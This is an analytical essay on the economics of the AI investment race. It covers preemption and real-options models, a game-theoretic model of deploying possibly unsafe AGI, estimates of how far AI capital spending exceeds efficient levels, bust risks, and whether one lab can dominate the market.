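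The best evidence that rivalry makes people hurry comes from structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. For *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used a public database that records when teams finished their work and objective measures of its quality. They estimated how promising each protein looked in advance. The more promising proteins attracted more competition, and scientists worked on them faster and less carefully. These patterns were weaker among researchers whose jobs gave them less reason to care about being first, which suggests that the race was at least partly responsible.

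In a companion study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein compared the winners of these races with the teams they beat. The losers' papers received about 20% fewer citations and were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, which is a real penalty but far from winner-take-all. Scientists in the field whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a considerably larger penalty. People can therefore rush as if the winner took everything, even when second place is still worth a good deal.

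## Why would a firm build before building is profitable?

A firm that can choose when to build should usually wait until well after the point where it expects to break even. The threat of a rival building first can remove most of that delay. It can even push the firm into building at an expected loss if coming second would leave the firm worse off than it is now.

### The value of waiting

A firm that builds too early usually can't get its money back. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At a discount rate of 10%, building now has an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit is $386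 in today's money. It gives up a year's sales but avoids building in the half of cases where the factory would be worth only $550.

The extra $86 is the option value of waiting, which is what a firm gains by delaying an irreversible investment until it knows more. If the factory costs less than $642, or the chance of a price rise is above 88%, the firm gains nothing by waiting and should build at once.

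The values of real projects keep changing. If a project costs I and its value V drifts up and down at random, the firm should build only when

V ≥ I × β/(β − 1).

Here β depends on the interest rate r, the volatility σ of the project's value, and δ, the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value, which the firm gives up by waiting:

β = 1/2 − (r − δ)/σ² + √([(r − δ)/σ² − 1/2]² + 2r/σ²).

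If r and δ are both 4% and σ is 20% a year, β is 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The factor β/(β − 1) is also 2, so a firm should wait to build a $10 billion data centre until it would be worth $20 billion. At a volatility of 30%, the firm should wait until it would be worth about $28 billion. McDonald and Siegel first worked out this rule in *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982). They also found that waiting until benefits are twice the cost can be right under ordinary assumptions.

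By this standard, a firm that builds as soon as it expects any profit is investing too early. Majd and Pindyck studied projects that take a long time to build and found that investing this way could lead to gross overinvestment, even with moderate uncertainty.

But a firm can also have good reasons to hurry that are unrelated to rivals. If a data centre would earn 20% of its value each year instead of 4%, the factor falls from 2 to about 1.12, because the firm forgoes much more income by waiting. Microsoft and others say they already can't supply all the capacity customers want. The case for waiting is also weaker if Alphabet could put surplus equipment to other uses, as Pichai says, because the investment is then easier to reverse.

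### How a rival brings the date forward

These calculations assume that the opportunity will still be there next year. In *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, Fudenberg and Tirole (1985) studied what happens when a rival might take the opportunity first. With two firms, each tries to move before the other, so the first move comes earlier and earlier until going first is worth no more than going second.

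Suppose a new market for AI services will open at the start of 2035. The market's annual profit will start at zero and grow by $2 billion a year, and a firm needs a $100 billion data centre to serve it. A firm on its own gets all the profit, while two firms split it equally. Capital costs 10% a year, so a data centre has to earn $10 billion a year to cover that cost. A firm with no rival would build at the start of 2040, when the market's annual profit reaches $10 billion. A second firm should wait until 2045, when half the market's annual profit reaches $10 billion.

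The table gives each firm's total profit, in present value at the start of 2035, if the second firm builds in 2045.

| First firm builds | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| January 2040 | $47.7bn | $36.8bn |
| January 2039 | $47.1bn | $36.8bn |
| January 2038 | $45.0bn | $36.8bn |
| January 2037 | $41.0bn | $36.8bn |
| April 2036 | $36.8bn | $36.8bn |
| January 2036 | $35.0bn | $36.8bn |

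If one firm plans to build in 2040, the other can build in 2039 and make $47.1 billion instead of $36.8 billion. The first firm then has a reason to move to 2038, and so on. This stops at April 2036, because before then each firm would rather let the other go first. One firm therefore builds in April 2036, almost four years earlier than it would without a rival. At first it earns only about $2.5 billion a year, a quarter of what its capital costs. It still expects to profit overall, but building early has used up the whole $10.9 billion advantage of being first.

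Suppose that the first firm to build keeps the market forever and the second gets nothing. A firm with no rival would still build in 2040, and its profit would be worth $121 billion. With a rival, each firm wants to build as soon as it would break even. That happens in early 2028, seven years before the first customer arrives, and the race eliminates the entire $121 billion profit. Nobody would leave chips idle for seven years, because they would be obsolete before the market opened. Land and power connections keep their value for much longer, so a firm has more reason to secure those early.

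Preemption (acting early to stop a rival from acting first) doesn't by itself make a firm build at an expected loss, since the firm can always stay out and lose nothing. A firm will build at an expected loss only if staying out would be worse, for example because a rival's victory would destroy its existing business.

Fudenberg and Tirole's result that two firms end up equally well off doesn't extend to three or more. With several AI companies in the race, the leader might keep some of its advantage.

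### Building to keep rivals out

A firm can also build early, or build more than it needs, to discourage others from entering. In 1977 the economist Michael Spence proposed that an established firm could hold spare capacity as a threat to flood the market if a newcomer arrived. But the threat works only if the firm would carry it out. Avinash Dixit made this the central question of *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence* (1980). In Dixit's model, the established firm builds before the newcomer decides whether to enter. By then the established firm has already paid for its capacity and needs to cover only its running costs, while the newcomer still has to pay for both.

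Suppose computing capacity rents for $100 a unit, minus $1 for every unit on the market. Each unit costs $40 to build and nothing to run, and a newcomer has to pay another $150 to enter. An established firm safe from competition would build 30 units and make $900. But if a newcomer could enter, it would add 15 units and make $75, cutting the established firm's profit to $450. If the established firm builds 36 units instead, it makes $864 and the newcomer stays out, because the best the newcomer could do is add 12 units and lose $6. The six extra units reduce the established firm's profit by $36 but prevent the $450 loss that entry would cause.

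The threat is believable because the established firm would gain nothing by leaving any of its 36 units idle, even if the newcomer entered the market. If it had built nothing in advance, it would respond to a newcomer by building only 20 units.

The established firm uses all its capacity in this example, so full data centres aren't evidence against deterrence. In other models, an established firm may hold capacity it doesn't use. *Capacity Precommitment as a Barrier to Entry* (Allen, Kovenock and colleagues, 1995) finds this when firms compete on price after building. Deterrence works in that model because building takes time, as it does with data centres.

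Reserving scarce chips, power and sites can deter rivals more cheaply than building extra capacity, because it raises their costs. If the established firm's reservations raised the newcomer's building cost from $40 to $46 a unit, the established firm could keep the newcomer out with just the 30 units it wanted anyway.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether AI companies are building to deter rivals. Alphabet's $924 billion of purchase commitments could shut rivals out, but a company that only expected many customers would sign the same contracts. Refusing to rent spare capacity to competitors would be better evidence of deterrence, but Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX all rent computers to Anthropic. A large stock of chips bought in 2026 will also deter few newcomers in 2031, though a good site with a power connection still might.

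### When both firms wait

A rival can also make a firm more cautious. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 2002) combines the option value of waiting with a winner-take-all patent race. Each of two firms can pay a fixed cost to start research, which then succeeds at a constant hazard rate. The patent's value varies randomly over time.

The firm that starts first gains a lead, but it also prompts its rival to start sooner, because the rival could now lose the prize at any moment and so has less to gain by waiting. A firm that foresees this may decide not to start the race at all. Weeds compares the two firms to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until someone breaks away near the end.

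The table applies Weeds's formulas to research that costs $100 billion and has a hazard rate of 20% a year at each firm. The interest rate is 4%, and the value of the prize has no trend. Each figure is the value the prize must reach before a firm starts.

| | Volatility of 20% a year | Volatility of 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival | $240bn | $761bn |
| First firm in a race | $126bn | $187bn |
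| Second firm in a race | $293bn | $510bn |
| Both firms, if they wait and start together | Not stable | $1,395bn |

At 20% volatility, competition removes nearly all the value of waiting. When the prize is worth $126 billion, a firm with no rival would value its opportunity at about $28 billion, while each of two rivals would value its own at about $1 billion. At 60% volatility, both firms can wait until well after a single firm would have started. A race is still possible, but both firms do better by waiting, so Weeds considers waiting the more reasonable prediction. With these numbers, waiting together becomes stable at a volatility between 40% and 50%.

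It isn't obvious which column better describes AI. Pindyck called 20% or 30% conservative for many projects, and estimates of what AGI would be worth vary far more than that. But waiting becomes less likely as the hazard rate rises, and some labs think they are only a few years from success. If the hazard rate is very high, the first firm starts as soon as it expects to break even.

When a shared wait ends in Weeds's model, both firms start investing at the same time and spending jumps. Similarly, the hyperscalers' capex was flat in 2022 and 2023 and then rose sharply at several companies together. However, the same thing would have happened if they had all discovered that AI was more useful than they had thought.

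The firms in Weeds's model invest only once, while hyperscalers add capacity every year. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* models two firms that keep adding capacity as a market grows unpredictably. If demand is volatile enough, they expand together at the date that is best for society. Under a wide range of realistic conditions, competition to build first doesn't use up their profits.

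### Deploying AGI at an expected loss

A race for AGI might go further than these models allow, because an unsafe AGI could harm the loser as much as the winner. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models two players, representing the United States and China, that must decide when to deploy AGI. The same algebra works for two firms.

AGI is worth V to the first firm to deploy it, and deployment costs I. The probability that AGI is safe is π. If it is unsafe, the resulting catastrophe costs each firm D, whichever of them deployed it. In the winner-take-all case, the expected payoffs are:

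- First firm: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second firm: −(1 − π)D

Tan calculates two thresholds from these payoffs. Going first is better than going second once V exceeds I/π. The catastrophe appears in both payoffs, so it cancels out of this comparison. It does affect the second threshold, [I + (1 − π)D]/π, which V must exceed for going first to have a positive expected value.

If the chance of safety is 50%, deployment costs 1 and a catastrophe costs each firm 10, a firm would rather deploy first than second once AGI is worth more than 2, but expects to profit only once it is worth more than 12. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". For example, if AGI is worth 5, the first firm's expected payoff is 2.5 − 5 − 1 = −3.5 and the second firm's is −5, so each would rather be first even though both expect to lose. A planner who counted the harm to both firms would wait until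 AGI was worth 22.

Making the catastrophe ten times worse raises the second threshold from 12 to 102 but leaves the first at 2. Tan therefore argues that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinced everyone of the danger, would do little to slow the race. Such a disaster could even speed the race up if each firm trusted itself more than its rival. A firm that puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45% will deploy once AGI is worth 1 instead of 2. According to Zarkesh, Anthropic's employees trust their own company more than its rivals.

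The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes everything. If the second firm got about 45% of AGI's value, neither firm would hurry to deploy before AGI was worth 22, the planner's threshold.

### What if nobody goes first?

Tan compares going first with going second, which assumes that at least one firm will deploy. If neither does, there is no catastrophe and each gets zero. The table gives one firm's expected payoff when AGI is worth 5. If both go ahead, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first pays the cost of deployment.

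| | Rival goes ahead | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Firm goes ahead | −4.25 | −3.5 |
| Firm holds back | −5 | 0 |

Each firm does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. The situation is stable if both go ahead or if both hold back, but both firms are much better off holding back. The race to disaster therefore happens only if each firm expects the other to go ahead.

Tan makes a similar calculation for a nuclear standoff, where waiting is worth zero because the threat of retaliation keeps the peace, and a worse catastrophe does make a first strike less attractive. Tan says AGI is different because a firm or country that loses the race can't retaliate. But even without fear of retaliation, a rival has a reason to hold back if deploying would leave it 3.5 worse off.

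In several other models of the race, holding back has its own payoff. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, finds that mutual restraint becomes stable once the risk of catastrophe is high enough. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. In Tan's example with AGI worth 5, the risk must exceed about 27%.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar conclusion for two countries that will develop AGI either way but can speed up by sacrificing safety. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the first country and 20 to the second, and speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 75%. The country then gains 25% of the difference of 80, or 20. If each country's loss from the shared danger is less than 20, both will speed up whatever the other does.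 If the loss is more than 20, both can hold back, though each will still speed up if it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma for this reason, and Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms has the same structure when the danger is large.

Tan replies that the race is already under way. The United States and China are both spending more on AGI despite the warnings, so each has good reason to expect the other to continue. This is a fair point about expectations, but the size of the catastrophe still matters. A warning shot could change what each side expects of the other and move both from racing to restraint. Heavy spending on development also doesn't prove that a company or government would deploy a system it thought had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe.

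Tan's thresholds also omit the option value of waiting, which Tan leaves for future research. In the model, the chance of safety after τ years of research is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ measures how fast researchers learn. If λ is 20% a year, the chance is 50% after three and a half years and 75% after seven. With AGI worth 12, a firm that deploys after three and a half years breaks even. Waiting another three and a half years raises its expected profit to 5.5, or about 3.9 after discounting at 10% a year. So a firm with no rival should often wait even when AGI is worth more than 12, and fear of a rival can cause harmful haste over a wider range of AGI values than Tan's thresholds suggest.

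### From deployment to data centres

The catastrophe in Tan's model comes from deploying AGI, not from building a data centre, which a company could use for ordinary AI services or safety research. So the thresholds of 2 and 12 can't show how much capital spending is too much. But the cancellation in Tan's algebra has a commercial counterpart. If a company will suffer a loss whoever builds, that loss can't deter it from building.

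This is why Arrow's replacement effect disappears when a rival would make the old business obsolete anyway. But mutual restraint is much less likely in the AI race than in Tan's model, because a newcomer such as OpenAI has no old business to lose and would gain by building even if no one else did.

Timing matters more for data centres than for deployment. A company could deploy a finished model quickly, but a data centre takes much longer to build, so the company has to commit before it knows what its rivals will do. Borrowing can let it commit sooner than its own cash would allow. It can still decide later not to deploy AGI, and an executive might approve the data centre just to keep the option of deploying.

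Once the firm has built, though, it has more reason to deploy. In Tan's example, suppose deployment costs 1 in total and the firm has already spent 0.9 of that on data centres it can't resell. Deploying now costs only another 0.1, so the AGI value above which going first is better than going second falls from 2 to 0.2. The value at which deployment stops being an expected loss falls only from 12 to 10.2.

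## How large is the excess in models fitted to the AI boom?

Models of contests, patent races and preemption show whether a race raises or lowers spending, but estimating by how much requires real figures. Two papers from mid-2026 use the AI companies' own figures. *The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the BIS, treats the boom as a contest and estimates how far investment exceeds the level that would be best for society. Wachter and Wachter study much the same spending without modeling a contest, and infer that the companies expect AI to become far more productive. The papers disagree more about their starting assumptions than about the data.

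### A contest for a few dominant positions

The firms in Rungcharoenkitkul's model compete for a small number of leading positions in a winner-take-most market. Business stealing pushes their investment above the efficient level, which depends on the technology's return to society, not on which firms lead.

Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's parameters to fit company accounts and disclosed deals. In a conservative baseline, investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level. If demand for AI is less elastic, investment is around three times that level.

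Wachter and Wachter expected the five largest spenders to have $755 billion of capex in 2026. If all of it were for AI and the same ratios applied, the efficient amount would be about $500 billion in the first case and $250 billion in the second. Even $250 billion is well above the $155 billion that the companies spent in 2022, so they could be investing far too much in AI even if it warrants much more investment than it used to get.

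Elasticity measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. Suppose the industry expands its capacity by 50% and prices fall until customers use all of it. If each 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%, prices fall by 18% and the industry's revenue rises by 22%. If each 1% cut raises sales by only 0.8%, prices fall by 40% and revenue drops by 10%, so the industry as a whole has spent money to earn less. But one firm expanding alone could still gain, because its rivals would lose most of the revenue.

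The disclosed deals are an imperfect guide to what companies have committed. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) separates signed contracts from announced agreements, letters of intent and analysts' totals, and warns that they carry very different legal and economic weight. Treating a letter of intent as a firm order would overstate how tightly the industry is bound together.

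A harder problem is that company accounts can't show how decisive spending is, or how many leaders the market will have room for.

### Why a race makes a bust likelier and deeper

A company that borrows and signs contracts early can't easily shrink its plans if demand disappoints. Suppose a company's AI revenue next year is equally likely to be anything from $50 billion to $150 billion. If it has $60 billion of fixed payments, there is a 10% chance that its revenue won't cover them. If it commits to more capacity early and its fixed payments rise to $80 billion, the chance is 30%.

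*The AI investment race* finds the same pattern across the industry. Firms hurry to commit in order to gain a head start, which makes a bust more likely. Only a strong improvement in what AI can produce keeps the boom going.

Shortages can add to the rush to invest. According to the BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), the opening chapter of its annual economic report, scarce chips and electricity may push companies to lock in future capacity through long contracts. These contracts protect companies against current shortages but leave them exposed if demand later weakens.

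Debt makes the bust deeper because it can force companies to sell equipment when prices are falling. Suppose a company owns $100 billion of chips and can borrow up to 70% of their resale value. If that value falls by 20%, its borrowing limit drops from $70 billion to $56 billion.

| Company's debt before the fall | Chips it must sell to get back within the limit |
|---|---|
| $50bn | None |
| $60bn | $13bn |
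| $70bn | $47bn |

The sales are larger than the excess debt because each dollar of chips sold repays a dollar of debt but also lowers the limit by 70 cents. The sales then push the price down further, and companies that were within their limits may have to sell too.

Specialised equipment loses the most value in these forced sales, which economists call fire sales. Other AI companies could make the best use of AI chips, but in a bust they are short of money too. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny made this argument in a 1992 paper that *The AI investment race* cites.

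Fire sales usually help newcomers, who can buy equipment cheaply. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, argue that AI will be an exception because chips, unlike the telecoms assets sold after 2001, become obsolete too quickly for the surplus to help new competitors. That seems right for old chips. But if a bust came while most chips were a year or two old, buyers would still get several useful years from them, and the buildings and power connections would last much longer.

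Failure can also spread from one company to another. Suppose a lab collapses and stops paying its cloud suppliers $30 billion a year. If one supplier was due the whole amount and has only $15 billion of spare cash flow, it is $15 billion short and may default on its own debts. If three suppliers with the same spare cash flow shared the contract, each would lose $10 billion and could cover the loss. This is why a more concentrated network is more dangerous in Rungcharoenkitkul's analysis. But sharing the contract doesn't help if the shock is large enough. If the lab had been paying $60 billion, all three suppliers would be short.

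Signed AI contracts are concentrated in this way, and circular deals add to the suppliers' losses. The BIS also says that companies disclose the terms of these deals poorly, and that some may have pledged the same asset to several lenders.

Others at the BIS sounded less worried in January 2026. Aldasoro and colleagues thought the risks to financial stability from the AI boom appeared moderate, although they said the boom would last only if AI firms met high earnings expectations.

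A bust in America might not end the race either. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* contrasts American AI investment, which depends on investor confidence, with Chinese investment, which depends on state industrial policy. If investors were disappointed, American companies could be forced to cut back while their Chinese competitors kept building and charged less.

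### What happens if AI disappoints

In its annual report, the BIS uses the contest model to compare two futures. In one, AI delivers its full expected revenue. In the other, its productivity is 50% lower, some partnerships between companies dissolve, and indebted firms hold fire sales. For each, the BIS calculates the AI sector's net surplus, defined as revenue minus capex and debt payments, at different levels of spending.

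The surplus shrinks as competition drives capex up, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints. If customers will eventually pay a fixed $5 trillion, the sector comes out $3 trillion ahead after spending $2 trillion, but only $2 trillion ahead after spending $3 trillion. If they pay half as much, spending $2 trillion still leaves a surplus of $0.5 trillion, but spending $3 trillion loses $0.5 trillion.

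The BIS considered total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion for 2025–2030, and it cites a projection of $3–4 trillion by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. If the five largest spenders stayed at their estimated 2027 level for three more years, their total for 2025–2030 would be about $5.5 trillion, above both ranges, though some of that wouldn't be for AI.

A negative surplus would be bad for the companies, but it wouldn't prove that society was worse off. The measure leaves out any benefit customers get beyond what they pay. It also subtracts interest, which is income to the lender.

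Other forecasters' estimates of how much revenue AI would need differ widely. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a policy paper, cites analysts at J.P. Morgan, who expect $5 trillion of AI infrastructure investment over five years and think $650 billion of annual revenue would justify it. Consultants at Bain put the revenue needed at $2 trillion a year. J.P. Morgan's figure looks low. At a 10% return, $650 billion a year would take about 15 years to repay $5 trillion, even if running costs were zero, and most of the chips would be obsolete long before then. Neither figure separates spending caused by a race from spending that companies would have chosen anyway.

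### What the spending implies if it is sensible

Wachter and Wachter instead start by assuming that the last dollar invested just breaks even. In their model, if nothing else changes, the amount of capital (equipment and buildings) that the AI sector wants is proportional to its productivity. Companies that plan to own 2.7 times as much capital must therefore think that AI has become about 2.7 times as productive.

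A rough calculation comes close to their figure. If a sixth of all capital wears out each year and the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the companies owned $930 billion of capital that year. Adding their actual and expected spending through 2027, and subtracting a sixth each year for wear, brings the total to about $2.56 trillion, or 2.75 times the 2022 amount.

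The estimate moves a good deal with these inputs:

- If $55 billion of each year's spending had nothing to do with AI, the rise is 3.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter note that counting ordinary investment as AI investment makes their own estimate too low.
- If a third of the capital wears out each year, the rise is 4.1-fold.
- If spending in 2027 only matches 2026, the rise is 2.4-fold.

Wachter and Wachter then give AI a 50% annual chance of another jump of the same size for two years. The first jump alone adds 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030, and the most optimistic scenario adds 58. AI's share of the economy ranges from 8% to 39%. They use share prices to estimate a 4% annual chance of another jump after 2030, which assumes that investors are valuing the companies sensibly.

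Even the low end is far above economists' estimates based on listing the tasks AI can do. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise economy-wide productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. Wachter and Wachter describe their most modest scenario as ten times larger than estimates of this kind. The companies may know something Acemoglu didn't, which is plausible given how much AI has improved since 2024, or they may be spending too much.

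### Telling a race from optimism

Wachter and Wachter call their break-even assumption conservative, because companies that expected to do better than break even must be more optimistic still. Firms in a contest also spend until their last dollar breaks even, but some of that dollar's return comes from rivals. Wachter and Wachter treat the AI sector as a single investor with no rivals, so the whole return has to come from higher productivity.

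If the race makes companies spend 1.5 times the efficient amount each year from 2024 to 2027, only two-thirds of their spending reflects what they think of the technology. Repeating the rough calculation with two-thirds of the spending gives a productivity rise of 2.0 instead of 2.75. The table adds two explanations that involve neither a race nor a mistake. Both calculations use Wachter and Wachter's formulas and assume that a third of the sector's income goes to the owners of capital.

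| What else is going on | Productivity rise that fits the same spending |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.75-fold |
| Investors now accept an 8% return instead of 12% | 2.2-fold |
| The race makes spending 1.5 times the efficient level | 2.0-fold |
| Companies see a 50% chance of another equal jump within a year | 1.9-fold |
| The race makes spending three times the efficient level | 1.2-fold |

Total spending is the same in every row, so it can't show which row is right. Several rows could also be partly right at once. The BIS finds that since the pandemic, investors have demanded much less compensation for the risk of holding the largest American shares, which supports the second row.

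Finding out later that the companies had built too much wouldn't show whether a race was the cause. In the fourth row, each company makes a sensible bet on a jump that may not come. If it doesn't, they will own about 43% more capital than they need, which is close to the excess in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline. Anyone who then saw the idle data centres might reasonably blame a race.

Evidence about individual companies could help more, especially if it showed how much of their capex is defensive, as *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* uses the term. Share prices might provide some of this evidence. If Alphabet's shares fall when Microsoft raises its capex, investors may think Microsoft is about to take Alphabet's customers, whereas if they rise, investors may think Microsoft has seen strong demand for AI in general. A single announcement could easily lead investors to both conclusions, so this method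 would require many announcements.

### What would change the answers

Demand matters at least as much to Wachter and Wachter's result as to Rungcharoenkitkul's. They assume that the AI sector can sell any amount at the same price when it decides how much to invest. If extra output lowers the price, productivity has to rise much further to justify the same capital. In the rough calculation, the required rise goes from 2.75-fold to 4-fold if a 1% price cut raises sales by 5%, and to more than 12-fold if it raises sales by 2%. If the cut raises sales by only 1%, customers' total spending stays the same, and no rise in productivity can justify more capital.

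These figures are based on the assumption that better AI only makes existing services cheaper. But better AI also creates new services that people will pay extra for. So the 2.7-fold rise is best understood as a rise in the value of what AI capital produces, whether it comes from better technology or stronger demand.

AI could also weaken the demand it depends on. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* that large-scale automation would shift the economy from consumption towards investment. Workers who lose their jobs buy less, and the shrinking consumer market reduces the reward for further innovation. In the BIS report's scenario based on this model, growth first speeds up and later falls below its historical trend of 2% a year. Companies that foresaw the slowdown would invest less, and the rest would end up with capacity that too few customers could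 afford to use.

Spending rises with the size of the prize under both interpretations, so the size of the prize can't be used to tell them apart. Doubling the prize in a contest doubles total spending, and doubling productivity in Wachter and Wachter's model doubles the capital worth having. If executives decided that AGI was worth twice as much, spending would jump in either case.

The number of winners matters, but less than one might expect. In 1996 Derek Clark and Christian Riis published a model of contests with several winners, which *The AI investment race* also cites. In their model, firms compete for the prizes one at a time, and each firm's spending counts in every round until it wins. The table applies the model to five equal firms and prizes worth $4 trillion in total.

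| Number of equal prizes | Total spending |
|---|---|
| 1 | $3.2tn |
| 2 | $2.7tn |
| 3 | $2.1tn |
| 4 | $1.3tn |
| 5 | $0 |

Going from one winner to two cuts spending by only 16%. With four winners, the firms still spend almost a third of the prize money, because nobody wants to be the one left out. A large excess therefore requires some of the serious competitors to expect to lose, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that a single company will take the whole market.

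The excess is more sensitive to spillovers, which are benefits to people who didn't pay for the investment. By Wachter and Wachter's formulas, again with a third of income going to capital, 1.5 times the original efficient level would be exactly right if AI's output were worth 31% more to society than the efficient benchmark assumes. Justifying three times the original level would require the output to be worth just over twice what the benchmark assumes.

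An extra 31% isn't much for a technology that might speed up scientific research or help competitors who copy it. But spillovers can also be harmful. The BIS reports that demand for computing is already putting pressure on electricity prices, and it warns that a fall in AI shares could make households cut their spending. AI would also harm the workers it displaces. If these harms outweighed the unpaid benefits, the efficient level would be lower and the excess larger than 1.5 times.

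## Can one firm win the AI market?

In September 2023, it looked as though one firm might win the AI market. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model, and *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described a tendency towards natural monopoly, meaning a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. Fourteen months later, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) called competition among the labs fierce.

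They still thought a single firm could come to dominate the market. Training a model is expensive but copying it is cheap, a popular model can learn from its users, and customers dislike switching. Search engines and other digital platforms became dominant partly for these reasons. A leading AI firm also has an advantage those platforms lacked, because a better model can speed up research on the next one.

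### How many labs can the market pay for?

Every lab has to pay the full cost of training its own model, and that money has to come from what customers spend minus the cost of running the models. The number of labs that can survive is roughly that remainder divided by what it costs one lab to stay at the frontier. If customers spend $200 billion a year, half of that goes on running the models, and each lab needs $25 billion a year to keep up, there is room for four labs. If the cost of keeping up then triples every year while the market doubles, there is room for two labs a year later and one the year after that.

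Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled each year, and they were unsure whether costs or the market would grow faster. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that businesses were spending $177 billion on deploying AI by September 2026, 5.4 times as much as a year earlier. If the market in the example grew that fast while costs tripled, it would have room for seven labs after a year.

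Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, also estimates that AI brings in $1.70 of revenue for every dollar spent on developing models. That revenue covers the development spending only if running the models costs less than about 41% of revenue.

Running a model also takes far more computing than answering a web search. AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, now account for 80% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models. A lab with a better model therefore won't have enough chips to take over the market immediately.

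### Do more users make a better model?

Unlike a social network user, a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. Users' conversations provide training data, but Korinek and Vipra don't think this data is the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can favour the firm that is behind if each extra batch of data helps much less than the last.

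Having far more conversations to learn from has not put OpenAI's models ahead of Anthropic's. ChatGPT had more than 81% of the sessions on six leading chatbots in September 2026, and Claude had less than 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Yet the two companies' best models were level in October on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Data could still matter in particular fields, since Anthropic may learn more about programming from its business customers than OpenAI learns from casual chat.

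### Are customers stuck?

Kshirsagar and Chen argue that the decisive contest is over applications, where businesses build AI into their daily work. Connecting a model to a company's systems can take months. The company also writes instructions and tests for that model, trains its staff, gets security approvals and signs multi-year contracts. Kshirsagar and Chen compare this with Google's search engine, which stayed dominant although users could switch with one click. Leaving an AI supplier is much harder, so they expect early leaders to keep their customers even if someone else offers a better model for less.

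Payment records suggest that many businesses avoid relying on one supplier. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses in the data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 56.8% paid for AI of any kind. So at least 28.6% paid both labs, which is half of the businesses that paid for AI. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) uses earlier Ramp data and reports that businesses switch models easily as performance and prices change.

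But *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that any payment counts, so a business with one cheap subscription counts as much as one that has rebuilt its operations around Claude. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the two labs' revenue. Leaving would take those businesses the most work, but they can also best afford the engineers to do it.

Kshirsagar and Chen's prediction depends on models no longer improving much, which they thought was already happening in 2025. But models have kept improving quickly. In the scenario they considered implausible, where more computing keeps producing better models, they expect customers to choose mainly on quality. Even their lock-in scenario has several winners, because Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google would each keep their customers.

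### How close are the followers?

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored 169 on Epoch's index in October 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the closest Google had come to the lead since February.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap by finding when a public proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. The gap at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, so there is no clear trend.

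The followers are probably further behind than these figures suggest. Raschka notes that labs may have better models that they haven't released. Open-weight models were six to seven months behind on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and they struggled even with well-defined tasks when Epoch tested models on work from its own office.

Followers catch up partly because the leaders' ideas spread. Researchers trained Alpaca, an early open model, on the answers of a closed one. New labs hire people from the leaders, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A newcomer with enough money can also move quickly. xAI had one of the three best models within 17 months of its founding. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) calls the pattern a "rubber-band dynamic" and thinks its future depends on whether the leading labs can stop others from copying them. Those labs have become much more secretive about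 their research since ChatGPT appeared.

### Market shares and prices

OpenAI leads among consumers, while Anthropic leads among businesses. The table adds figures on chatbot users from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, as reported in Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business spending on direct access to models | 31% | 55% | 9% |
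| American businesses paying the company (October) | 40.6% | 44.8% | – |
| Chatbot users (June) | 46.4% | 10.3% | 27.7% |
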